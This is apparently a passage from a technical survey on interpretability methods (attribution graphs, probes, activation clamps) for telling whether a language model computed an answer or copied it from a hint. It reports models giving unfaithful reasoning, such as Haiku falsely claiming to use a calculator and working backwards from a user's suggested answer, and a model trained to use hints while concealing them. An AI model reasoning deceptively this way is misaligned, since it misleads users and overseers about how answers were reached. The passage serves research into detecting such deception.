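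### Which accounts of arithmetic describe computation

Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons and described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". In their account, many neurons each respond to a property of the operands or the result, such as its range or last digit, and together they favour the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found features that match these heuristics, but they also found that simple heuristics feed into more precise ones, so they prefer to call the mechanism a graph of heuristics.

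Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way models represent numbers. They found small sets of directions in the activations that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these directions preserved much of the model's performance. Their account is a trigonometric method known as the Clock algorithm. It places a number $a$ at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi a/T$ on a dial with $T$ positions, and adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, for example through

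$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b .$$

On a dial with ten positions, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9, and adding their angles gives 5. On a dial with 100 positions, adding the angles gives 95.

The accounts overlap a good deal. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as roughly the high- and low-precision parts of the trigonometric method. However, some important features, such as those for numbers that begin with 9, don't fit that method.

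Any of the three methods could describe a computed answer. The Clock algorithm is exact if the model carries it out precisely enough. Haiku's path for the last digit is also exact if its lookup features cover all pairs of digits. The features for "ends in 5", for example, also receive input from the feature for "7 plus 8". Whether Haiku's full method or a bag of heuristics is exact then depends on whether its rules together always leave only one candidate.

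A single graph can't show whether the two-path method counts as computation for two-digit addition, so we have to judge by the model's accuracy over many sums. The method counts as computation if the model uses it to get essentially all 10,000 sums right.

### Three pieces of written working

Lindsey and colleagues also traced steps in Haiku's written reasoning, comparing three cases in which readers can't tell from the text alone how the model obtained a number.

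In one example, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed a path from the 64 in the question, through features for its square root, to the digit 8. The model may well have remembered that the square root of 64 is 8, but it derived its answer from the number in the question, so the answer counts as computed.

In another example, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it couldn't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing. They could not rule out some computation that the graph did not capture. For example, the model might have favoured certain digits because cosines are more often close to 1 or −1 than to 0.

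The remaining case used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and to have got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so a cosine of 0.8 would lead to 4. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the 5 activated features for dividing by 5, and these promoted 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the suggestion. (The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.)

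The model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, but the 4 came from the suggestion and nothing in the path depended on 23423. By the definitions above, this is a copied answer in a different form. Finding arithmetic features on the path to an answer is therefore not enough to show that the answer was computed. The researcher also has to check that those features trace back to the operands.

To test this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features in the original model. Inhibiting any group reduced the activity of the groups after it in the graph. Inhibiting the features for "say 8" or for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8" made answers beginning with 8 less likely. Inhibiting the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 also moved the model away from 0.8.

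They then varied the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, the model's working consistently ended at whatever number the user had suggested. On the square-root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer, despite some second-guessing. This is the same test as changing the note from 95 to 87, but here it also checked the graphs. Each graph came from a single prompt and correctly predicted how the model would respond to others.

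The model could not compute the cosine, so there was no competing calculation. A correct note beside 36+59 is harder to interpret, because the model can do the sum and the copying and computing paths may both be active. In that case, one should trace the graph back from the output 95 and compare how much of its input comes from the note's 95 with how much comes from features such as "6 plus 9".

### What the graph can miss

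These three cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In these cases, they also already had a clear idea of what they might find. The results show that tracing can reveal a copied answer, but not how often it would do so for an answer someone found suspicious.

Tracing can fail at error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a path that reaches one can't be followed any further. In one prompt, which disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Disguised notes might cause the same problem. The standard graphs also leave out inactive features, so they don't show a route that the model suppressed. So finding no path from the note is only weak evidence that the model didn't copy.

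Feature labels can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the addition features from ordinary text examples, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that meant "the sum ends in 5". They noticed the mistake because they could test the feature on every two-digit sum. Such exhaustive testing is impossible for most subjects.

The most serious limit for detecting copying is that the graph doesn't show why an attention head attended to one place and not another, because the researchers fix the attention weights. The graph does include the information the heads move. In the cosine case, the researchers could see that the model used the suggested 4 but not why it attended to the suggestion.

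Another example shows how misleading this can be. Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered B. The graph showed little more than the letter B passing from the option to the answer. The model's knowledge that 1945 was correct didn't appear in the graph because it had affected where the heads attended.

The same could happen if the model checks a note of 95 against its own sum and attends to the note because the two agree. The graph might then show a direct path from the note to the output and no contribution from the sum, even though the model would have rejected a note of 87. A path from the note shows where the digits came from but doesn't rule out that the model checked them.

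Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If the residual stream at each position is approximately a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ with activations $a_i$, the match between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$ splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$q_t \cdot k_s \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i(t)\, a_j(s)\; v_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_j .$$

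The largest terms suggest why the head attended from one position to the other. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph to identify which heads to examine.

The researchers applied this to a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The relevant heads attended to "Sally" partly because of features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing these features from the keys of 3–10% of heads made the model predict common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that marked an option as correct. When the researchers suppressed these features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly.

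When the prompt includes a note, the same analysis could help show whether the heads attend to 95 because it is presented as an answer or because it matches the sum. However, attention weights depend on the relative scores of all positions, and the method doesn't automatically identify what lowered the scores of the other positions. It also loses some of the original graphs' simplicity, because influences through the MLPs are no longer linear.

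Tools of this kind are now public. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for interpretability research, announced OpenMOSS's circuit tracing, which includes attention. Anthropic's work has moved on to other questions. Its posts up to July 2026, as listed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, include a viewer for attention heads and a method for training Claude to describe its internal state in words. The most recent post, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that Claude can describe and reason with only a small set of its representations, while much more of its processing is automatic. That would fit Haiku's mistaken description of how it adds. No summary in the list mentions a revision of the addition or cosine cases.

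### Grouping features automatically

Interpreting attribution graphs by hand is too slow for checking thousands of answers. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automatically group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. They tested the groups on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. For 49 states, they suppressed the features for the original state and strengthened those for Texas. The answer changed to Austin in 40 cases with the automatic groups, 38 with Texas features chosen by people, and none with random features.

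Language models can also label the features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a method that produces useful groups but ignores each feature's layer and position and the influences between features. These are essential for detecting copying, because a feature for 95 means something different on the note's tokens than it does at "=". An automatic label such as "the number 95" would need the position added to be useful here.

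### Classifying answers by their graphs

Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking across many prompts for patterns in attribution graphs that separate genuine from misleading reasoning. Several groups have since trained classifiers on such graphs, though mostly to recognise wrong answers rather than copied ones.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, studied written reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, computed a graph for each reasoning step, and summarised the graph's shape in numbers, such as how many features were active in each layer and how densely they were connected. A classifier used these numbers to predict whether the step was correct. The data came from logical expressions, multi-step arithmetic and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems.

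The table gives the AUROC as a percentage. AUROC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing scores 50. The baselines included measures of the model's confidence and probes trained on the model's average activation over the step.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best baseline | Best activation probe |
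|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 53.6 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 54.4 |
| School word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 | 56.0 |

The graphs contained information that the baselines missed, but a threshold that caught 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps also flagged 37% of the correct ones. The signs of error differed between tasks, so a classifier trained on logic may not work on arithmetic. The researchers corrected some faulty steps by changing individual features, which suggests that at least some of these signs reflect causes of the errors.

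In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to questions that a model answers from retrieved documents. They used Llama-3 8B Instruct and three sets of questions that require combining several passages. For each set, they collected 500 answers that another language model judged correct and 500 that it judged incorrect, and kept half for testing. On average, their classifier was 11.53% more accurate than the model was when asked whether its own answer was right.

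The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more evenly spread influence. In another test, which mixed relevant and irrelevant passages, wrong answers showed stronger links from the question to answer words found in the passages, and weaker links among the words of the question. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model relying on text that only superficially matches the question. When they adjusted the model's attention to counter this reliance, accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%.

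This is closer to the problem of copying, but the labels still record only whether the answer was correct. A model that copies 95 from a correct note gives a correct answer, so a classifier trained on these labels wouldn't learn to flag it. A long path doesn't prove computation either, as the backward calculation from 4 to 0.8 shows.

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to detect misleading reasoning directly. Their method selects a few informative tokens in each sentence of the reasoning and traces a small graph for them. It then compares the sequence of graphs with a representation of the written sentences, and treats a large mismatch as a sign that the reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. They report better results than existing detectors on four datasets from FaithCoT-Bench,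 a benchmark of reasoning labelled as faithful or not.

A mismatch between a model's explanation and its internal features doesn't show whether the answer was copied or computed. Haiku said it carried the one when it added 36 and 59, which was unfaithful to its actual method, but it did compute the answer. A faithful explanation can also accompany a copied answer, as when a model writes "I'll use my colleague's answer" and does so.

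A classifier for copying needs examples where the source of the answer is known. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar made a model that could supply them. They trained Gemma 3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. They then looked for anomalies in its activity, using transcoders trained on the original model. Such anomalies may only show that training changed the model, so comparing the altered model's answers with and without hints is more useful.

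The two scores imply that the model got at least 60% of the questions right only with the hint. Those answers could serve as known examples of copying. The questions it also got right without the hint are harder to classify, because the model may have either copied or computed the answer. Researchers could apply a classifier trained on the clear cases to these, as they have tried with simpler probes on activations. But its results would be reliable only if copying leaves the same pattern when the model can answer without the hint.

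## Testing whether an intermediate value is present and used

A model that computes 36+59 has to combine 6 and 9 along the way. Training a probe to read the result of that step isn't enough to tell whether the model added or copied. A successful probe doesn't show that the model added, because the probe may compute the result itself from copied operands. A failed probe doesn't show that the model copied, since it may have missed a value that is there.

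### What a successful probe shows

A linear probe can compute an intermediate value that the model has not computed, such as the carry from 6+9. Suppose that attention heads have copied the last digits of both operands to the "=" position, but nothing has added them. The probe can still predict the carry correctly for every pair of digits by weighting each digit by its value, adding the two weights and checking whether the total is above 9.5.

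A probe also can't show whether the model uses a value. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this to the probe being trained separately from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a common safeguard, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels that it can only memorise, then subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. The difference, called selectivity, identifies probes that succeed by memorising, but not probes that accurately read something the model ignores.

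Models can store information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still read the tense of new sentences from the simplest network with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the word embeddings, taken from an earlier model. In a related test, starting from random embeddings reduced the probe's accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

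Arithmetic allows a sharper test, because the steps of a calculation are known in advance. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit at position $D$ is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B ,$$

which suggests computing $B^D$, then dividing, then taking the remainder. The models were right 99.83% of the time on new combinations of number and base. At the token for $D$, linear probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in $N/B^D$, as if the model were following the formula.

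Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from that token with what they would have read in another prompt. If the quotient travelled along this route, the answer should change when the other prompt has a different $N$ or $B$, but it never did. When only $D$ differed, the answer changed to the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. The answer positions were taking $D$ from this token and getting $N$ and $B$ elsewhere. The division may still happen at a later stage, which the experiment did not examine. Probes could also read some of the intermediate values quite well from untrained networks.

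A probe may also be reading the word that the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined written reasoning in which Qwen3.5-4B weighed several candidate answers. They took the activation just before the model named a wrong candidate, when the right answer had not yet appeared. A probe trained to read the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time. The same kind of probe trained to read the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. But with Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. In the running example, the model is about to write a 9 at "=" whether it copied or added, so a probe that reads a 9 there can't distinguish the two.

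Inspecting a probe's weights doesn't reliably show which features the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked internal features of Gemma-2-9B by how well they matched a truthfulness probe's direction and by how much they affected the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked highly on both changed the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for matching the probe and 1% for random features.

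### What a failed probe shows

The clearest evidence that a probe can miss a value comes from Merin's minimal pairs, mentioned earlier. Merin took 77 school word problems and made ten versions of each that differed only in the last digit of one number. Some problems had two numbers to vary, which gave 137 such families. If $h_{q,d}$ is the activation at the last prompt token for family $q$ with digit $d$, the minimal-pair probe reads

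$$\tilde h_{q,d} = h_{q,d} - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d'=0}^{9} h_{q,d'} .$$

The subtraction removes everything the ten versions share, such as the names, the wording and the other numbers. An ordinary probe receives $h_{q,d}$ itself. Merin tested both probes on kinds of problem not in their training data. The table gives the range of accuracy across the layers or loops Merin examined, and guessing would give 10%.

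| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 92–97% | 15–23% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 72–92% | 14–17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75–98% | 12–14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58–99% | 13–27% |

The ordinary probe fails because changing one digit changes the activation very little. In Ouro-1.4B, the ten versions of a question differed only 5–7% as much as different questions did, and the differences between questions lay along the same directions as the digit. The minimal-pair probe only tests whether the information is there. It isn't a better way to read new prompts, since it needs all ten versions of a question.

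This matters less when the prompts hardly vary. On bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe read the last digits of both operands with 96–100% accuracy. A failed probe is therefore stronger evidence when every prompt has the form "36+59=" than when the sums appear in varied stories and notes.

The minimal-pair results also weaken the case for trusting successful probes. A probe trained on numbers needed to solve the problem could also decode an irrelevant number, from an added sentence about park benches, with 78–97% accuracy. If that number reaches the last prompt token, the operands probably do too.

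Researchers can check a probe that finds nothing by adding an artificial signal and seeing whether the probe detects it. Han and colleagues added one for the final answer to their activations, and the probe recovered it even at a tenth of full strength. A real signal might still take a different form that the probe would miss. In another comparison, their probe for the next candidate did not train reliably, and they drew no conclusion from its failure.

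### Ruling out copies of the operands

Merin developed a protocol to test whether an intermediate value is more than a trace of the inputs and whether the model uses it. It starts with what a probe could achieve from copies alone. Suppose that the activation contains a code for each operand and nothing that depends on both, so that $h = f(a) + g(b)$. A linear probe gives each possible value $k$ of the label a score,

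$$w_k \cdot h + c_k = w_k \cdot f(a) + w_k \cdot g(b) + c_k ,$$

which is one number that depends on $a$ plus another that depends on $b$. A linear probe that receives the identities of the two digits directly can form every such score. Merin trains that probe and calls its accuracy the copy ceiling. The probe on the activations has to exceed it.

A case with two operands that are each 0 or 1 makes this concrete.

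| $a$ | $b$ | Last binary digit of $a+b$ | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the carry, the score $a+b-1.5$ is positive only in the last row, so the ceiling is 100%. For the last digit, the score $F(a)+G(b)$ would have to be positive in the middle two rows and negative in the other two. This is impossible because the middle two scores and the other two have the same sum, $F(0)+F(1)+G(0)+G(1)$. The probe can get at most three rows right, so the ceiling is 75%. If a probe on the activations gets all four right, the activations must contain something that depends on both operands together.

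A probe may be able to read a sum from a model's activations before the model has added the operands. When Merin gave Ouro-1.4B bare additions, a probe at the last prompt token read the last digit of the sum with 71% accuracy, against a ceiling of 10%. A later study probed for both the sum and the difference of the operands, using remainders after division by 5. Accuracy exceeded its ceiling by 37 percentage points for the sum and by 46 for the difference, which the model had not been asked to compute. The model had mixed the operands in a way that made many combinations readable, so being able to read the sum was no evidence that the model had added them yet.

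### Swapping the operation

A model that adds should hold the sum when the problem requires addition and the difference when it requires subtraction. Merin therefore writes each problem in two versions that differ only in the operation, such as a friend giving someone 59 stickers or taking 59 away. The labels are remainders after division by 5 rather than last decimal digits, because the last decimal digits of $a+b$ and $a-b$ are always both even or both odd. In the binary example, the last digits of $a+b$ and $a-b$ are identical, so the swap could not work there.

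The test first removes the part of the activations that each operand predicts on its own. It then measures what share of the remaining variance each label explains on new problems. If $V_+$ is the share in plus problems and $V_-$ the share in minus problems, then

$$D_+ = V_+(a+b) - V_+(a-b), \qquad D_- = V_-(a-b) - V_-(a+b),$$

$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}, \qquad N = \frac{V_+(a+b) + V_-(a-b)}{2} .$$

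$I$ measures how closely the activations track the operation, and $N$ is the average share that the needed value explains. The table gives invented shares for a model that adds or subtracts as the question requires and for one that only mixes its operands.

| Model | $V_+(a+b)$ | $V_+(a-b)$ | $V_-(a+b)$ | $V_-(a-b)$ | $I$ | $I/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the operation | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
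| Only mixes | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The mixing model favours the difference in both versions, so $D_+$ is −0.03 and $D_-$ is 0.03, and they cancel.

In practice, the mixing may depend on the operation, which can push $I$ above zero. To set a threshold for $I/N$, Merin built 420 sets of synthetic activations. Each contained copies of the inputs and a generic mixture of them, such as products of random codes or the output of a random network, but no term for the sum or difference. The largest $I/N$ was 0.19. Merin multiplied this by 1.5 and rounded up to get a threshold of 0.30, which none of 420 new sets passed.

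A value follows the operation if $I$ is at least $0.30N$ and reliably above zero, and both $D_+$ and $D_-$ are positive. It doesn't follow the operation if $I$ is reliably below $0.10N$. Any other result is unclear. These thresholds depend on the synthetic mixtures, and a real model may mix its inputs in some other way.

### Replacing the value

To find out whether the model uses the value, Merin replaces it with the value from another problem and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. This is activation patching restricted to a few directions, which Merin calls a clamp. The columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the differences between the average activations for different values. If $h$ is the activation for the original problem and $h'$ the one for its partner, the clamp is

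$$h \leftarrow h + U U^{\top}(h' - h) .$$

The danger is that these directions may overlap with those of a copied operand. Suppose that an activation has only two coordinates, one for a copied operand and one for the sum, and that the estimated direction for the sum is $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. The model hasn't added anything, so the sum's coordinate is zero in both problems, but the copied operand differs by 1. Then $h'-h = (1, 0)$, and the clamp changes the activation by

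$$u\,(u \cdot (1,0)) = (0.64,\ 0.48) .$$

Most of this change is to the copied operand, so if the answer moves towards the partner's, that may be because the model now adds a different operand.

Merin therefore removes the copy's directions from $U$ before clamping. Here that leaves $(0, 0.6)$, or $(0, 1)$ after rescaling, and the clamp no longer changes anything. However, the correction keeps only $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the original direction's squared length. When the codes for a value and its inputs overlap heavily, little may be left to test.

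Each clamp needs two comparisons. Replacing the whole activation shows whether that position can affect the answer. If it can't, the test can't be scored. Replacing random directions shows how often the answer changes by chance. Under Merin's rule, the model uses the value if the clamp produces the predicted answer at least 10 percentage points more often than random directions do, and the interval for that difference is entirely above zero. The model doesn't use the value if the interval's upper limit is below 2 points. Results between these are unclear.

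### Controls where the answer is known

Merin tested the clamp in Qwen2.5-7B on values that the model must be using. Some came from two-step problems such as $a=1+b$, $b=2+3$, in which the model writes $b$ and then $a$. The others came from two-hop recall, where the prompt asks for the capital of the country that contains a given city. For Lyon, the model would have to get from the city to France and then to Paris without writing "France".

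| Value and position | Clamp | Random directions | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$, one token before the model writes it | 61% | 0% | 95% |
| $b$, once written, for an answer four tokens later | 81% | 0% | 89% |
| Unwritten country, at the city's name | 79% | 0% | 85% |
| Unwritten country, at the last prompt token | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages measure how often the output changed to the one predicted by the partner's value. The results for $b$ are nearly guaranteed, since the clamp acts on a digit the model is about to write or has already written. The country is a much better control. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that models usually work out the linking entity in their lower layers and use it in the upper ones, and Merin's results from 1,038 cities fit this account.

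At the last prompt token, a simple classifier identified the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the whole activation there had no effect up to layer 20. A researcher who probed only this token would have detected the country where the model wasn't using it.

The original version of the operation swap compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance, and it failed its positive control. One token before the model wrote $b$, the test did not detect that $b$ depended on the operation, scoring 0.017 against a threshold of 0.05. Probes at that position could read even random functions of the two operands with 99–100% accuracy, so their accuracies for sums and differences could hardly differ.

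Merin replaced the earlier test with the version described above and set its rules before trying it on new cases. The new test correctly detected the answer $a$ in Qwen2.5-7B, with $I/N = 0.65$, and $b$ in Mistral-7B, with $I/N = 0.48$. Mistral-7B replaced smaller Qwen models that were not accurate enough at the task. Three tokens before the model wrote $b$, the new test gave an unclear result, so an unclear result far from the output can't show that a value is absent.

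Small transformers trained from scratch made it possible to test an unwritten value at a greater distance. Each prompt gave two numbers, $x$ and $z$, joined by a plus or minus sign $\circ$, then a semicolon, six filler tokens and a third number $w$. The right answer was

$$\bigl(T[\,x \circ z\,] + w\bigr) \bmod 23 ,$$

where all arithmetic wraps around at 23 and $T$ is a fixed reshuffling of the numbers from 0 to 22. A separate search had established that all five models held $x \circ z$ at the semicolon, eight tokens before the answer. The clamp detected its use there in every model and beat random directions by 60 to 98 percentage points. It detected nothing in five control models trained on a similar task that never requires $x \circ z$.

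In all five models, the new swap also gave a positive result at the semicolon and at every other position Merin scored. These included the fillers, where a probe could read $x \circ z$ but the model did not use it. One of 270 new synthetic mixtures also passed, so the test was not specific by the rule Merin had set in advance. A positive swap is evidence that the value is present, but only the clamp tests whether the model uses it.

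The clamp can also miss an intermediate value. In the same small models, Merin removed the directions of both operands from those of $x \circ z$, leaving only 26–44% of them. The clamp then detected the value in only three of the five models. In a fourth, the rule classed the value as unused, although the clamp without this correction changed the answer in 97% of cases.

### An unwritten sum in a looped model

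Merin applied the protocol to Ouro-1.4B, a looped model that passes its activations through the same layers up to four times. Some researchers hope that the extra loops work as a hidden form of step-by-step reasoning. The problems had the form $a+b-c$. For example, Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and then uses 13. The model writes 47 directly, so the intermediate sum of 60 never appears in the text. Merin looked for this sum at the digit 4, just before the model writes the 7.

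Two early studies found that $a+b$ was readable above its copy ceiling. The first fell short of the threshold set in advance, and Merin set a lower threshold for the second after seeing that result. Every problem also required a sum, so a bias toward sums in the model might explain the findings.

The operation swap addressed this. After removing the copies and the answer, $a+b$ explained 0.006 of the remaining variance in plus problems and $a-b$ explained 0.004. In minus problems, they explained 0.001 and 0.008. This gives $D_+ = 0.002$, $D_- = 0.007$ and $I/N$ of about 0.63, well above the threshold of 0.30. When Merin also removed the carry and the borrow, the ratio was 0.57, above the threshold of 0.25 calibrated for this case. But $a+b$ then led by only 0.001 in plus problems, so the result is only narrowly positive.

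Even a secure result would not show that the model formed the sum before the answer. Since $a+b$ equals the answer plus $c$, a model that reached 47 some other way could produce the same pattern by then adding 13. No probe can distinguish these possibilities, because both give the same labels.

Merin therefore looked at the end of the sentence that gives $b$, before the model has read $c$. The swap gave an unclear result there, though it would probably have detected a running total as strong as the signal found later. Replacing the activations over the end of that sentence changed the answer as predicted in only 0.1% of pairs, while replacing those at $b$'s own token did so in 91%, so the model was using $b$ directly to produce the answer.

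It is also unclear whether Ouro uses the sum when it writes the last digit. Clamping the sum through the first three loops changed the digit as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's directions. Under the original rule, which compared the sum's directions with those of $a-b$, the sum counted as unused. But that comparison later proved weak in the small models, and the comparison with random directions alone doesn't settle the question.

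### Sub-answers before the written working

The other application concerns whether a model works out the steps of a problem before writing them. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, argued that it works them out while writing. In a typical problem, the model has to find $A$ given $A=1+B$ and $B=2+3$. The sub-answer is $B=5$ and the answer is $A=6$.

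They trained a separate linear probe for every layer, token position and variable, with 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. They dated each value $v$ to the earliest position $t$ at which a probe in any layer $\ell$ exceeded 90% accuracy,

$$t^*(v) = \min\bigl\{\, t : \max_{\ell} \mathrm{acc}(t,\ell,v) > 0.9 \,\bigr\} .$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes reached at most 50.5% for the sub-answer and 17.9% for the answer before the written working began. They reached 100% for both during the working. Eight other models showed the same pattern on this kind of problem. Kudo and colleagues also patched activations and found that the final answer depended strongly on the written working but hardly at all on the problem statement. They concluded that the model had not derived the answer when it first read the problem.

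The patching supports this conclusion better than the probes do. When Merin repeated the probing, a probe at the last prompt token read one of the copied operands with only 59% accuracy, although minimal pairs showed that the operand was certainly there. A 90% threshold would have counted it as absent. So a sub-answer that a probe reads with 50.5% accuracy could also be present.

Weaker tests than the full protocol would have suggested an early sub-answer. In Merin's version, an ordinary probe read $b$ with 64% accuracy before the working. The probes also beat the copy ceiling by 12 to 38 percentage points, so the model had combined the operands in some way. But the operation swap gave unclear results at both positions tested, and the activations favoured the difference even in plus problems.

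In 30% of pairs, clamping $b$'s directions at the end of its equation changed the value of $b$ that the model later wrote. After Merin removed the copied digit's directions, the value changed in only 2% of pairs, while clamping the copied digit alone changed it in 96%. Nearly all of the sub-answer's apparent effect therefore came from the copied digit, which is an operand.

These clamps used a short form of working that didn't repeat the equation for $b$. In the original form, the model repeats the equation and can calculate $b$ from that text. Merin concludes that the protocol can't show whether the model holds $b$ before it starts writing.

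More decisive evidence came from problems that the model answered directly, with no working. Here Merin replaced the whole activation, in every layer, at all five positions between the equation for $b$ and the token before the answer. This avoids having to find $b$'s directions. The design paired problems with equal answers:

1. In the original problem, $a=1+b$ and $b=3+2$, so $b$ is 5 and the answer is 6.
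2. In the partner, $a=2+b$ and $b=3+1$, so $b$ is 4 and the answer is again 6.
3. If the replaced activations carry $b$ on its own, the model should combine the partner's 4 with the original 1 and answer 5, which is wrong for both problems.

This happened in 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activations at the operand that differed produced the predicted answer in 88–90% of pairs, so the method could detect an effect. The model evidently did not carry $b$ by itself across those five positions, which agrees with Kudo and colleagues.

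The test could not detect a finished answer, because the answer was 6 in both problems and replacing it would change nothing. Merin therefore ran the test again with pairs whose answers differed. This time the model gave the partner's answer in about 8% of pairs, which is above zero but below the 10% threshold, so the result is inconclusive. A later analysis traced most of the effect to the "=" just before the answer. At that point the model may carry the answer weakly, or it may carry the sub-answer or operands in a form it can use only together with the other number in the sum.

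All these tests of direct answers used one model with seven billion parameters, and only problems that it solved correctly. They provide little evidence about when much larger current models form their sub-answers.

### Applying the tests to a prompt with a note

Merin's prompts contained no notes. If a note is added, the model can copy from it, so the copy ceiling has to include the note's digits. If the note is always right, its last digit is always the last digit of the sum, so the ceiling is 100% and even a perfect probe can't show that the model added anything. The researcher has to vary the note and the operands independently to find the directions for the sum, and can then apply the clamp to prompts where the note is right.

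Suppose the prompt is "A colleague got 95. 36+59=", the model has already written the 9, and the partner's sum ends in 3. Removing the directions of the note and the operands leaves whatever code the model has for the sum itself. If replacing this code changes the next digit from 5 to 3, the model was using its own sum even though it could have copied. If the digit stays at 5, the model may have copied it, or the replacement may have missed its code for the sum.

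The obvious control is to run the same clamp on the same sums without the note. If the clamp changes the answer without the note but not with it, the case for copying is much stronger. If it changes the answer in neither case, we can't conclude anything about the note from the test. The control must also resemble the case being tested. A clamp that works on a digit one token before the model writes it might easily miss a sum that explains less than 1% of the variance, or one that the model formed several tokens earlier.

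## Classifiers that read the source of an answer from activations

The clamp works only if the researcher knows which intermediate value to look for, and few questions outside arithmetic have an obvious one. A more general approach is to collect answers whose sources are known and train a probe on the model's activations to classify each answer's source instead of predicting a digit.

### How to build one

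For the running example, the training data could be several thousand additions, some with notes, with each answer labelled "copied" or "computed". Labelling the answers is the hard part. A researcher can give the model only one possible source for each answer, so that the label is known in advance, or infer the label from whether a note changes the answer. Human annotators can mark whether an answer agrees with the prompt, but they can't see how the model reached it.

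The researcher must also choose which token's activations to read. Activations from just before the answer can't reflect words the model hasn't written yet. Activations from later tokens often give better accuracy, but the classifier may then be responding to the answer itself. The researcher can choose a layer using validation data or let the classifier learn a weighted mix of layers.

The training and test sets shouldn't share questions. If 36+59 appears in training with a note of 87 and in the test with a note of 42, the classifier may have memorized that the model can easily solve this sum.

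The classifier also has to beat a baseline that uses only the text. If every copied example contains a note and no computed example does, a program that searches for the word "colleague" scores 100%, so a perfect score from activations doesn't show that the classifier detects copying.

### Answers from the prompt and answers from memory

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created their labels by construction. Their data set, AttriWiki, separates answers that a model takes from a passage from those it recalls:

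1. They take passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages, and GPT-4o-mini picks up to three names from each.
2. They test in three ways whether the target model can produce each name from memory, for instance with a question or an unfinished dialogue. One success is enough for the name to count as known.
3. If the model knows the name, GPT-4o-mini deletes it from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If not, the name stays and GPT-4o-mini deletes a different one, so that both kinds of passage have a deletion.
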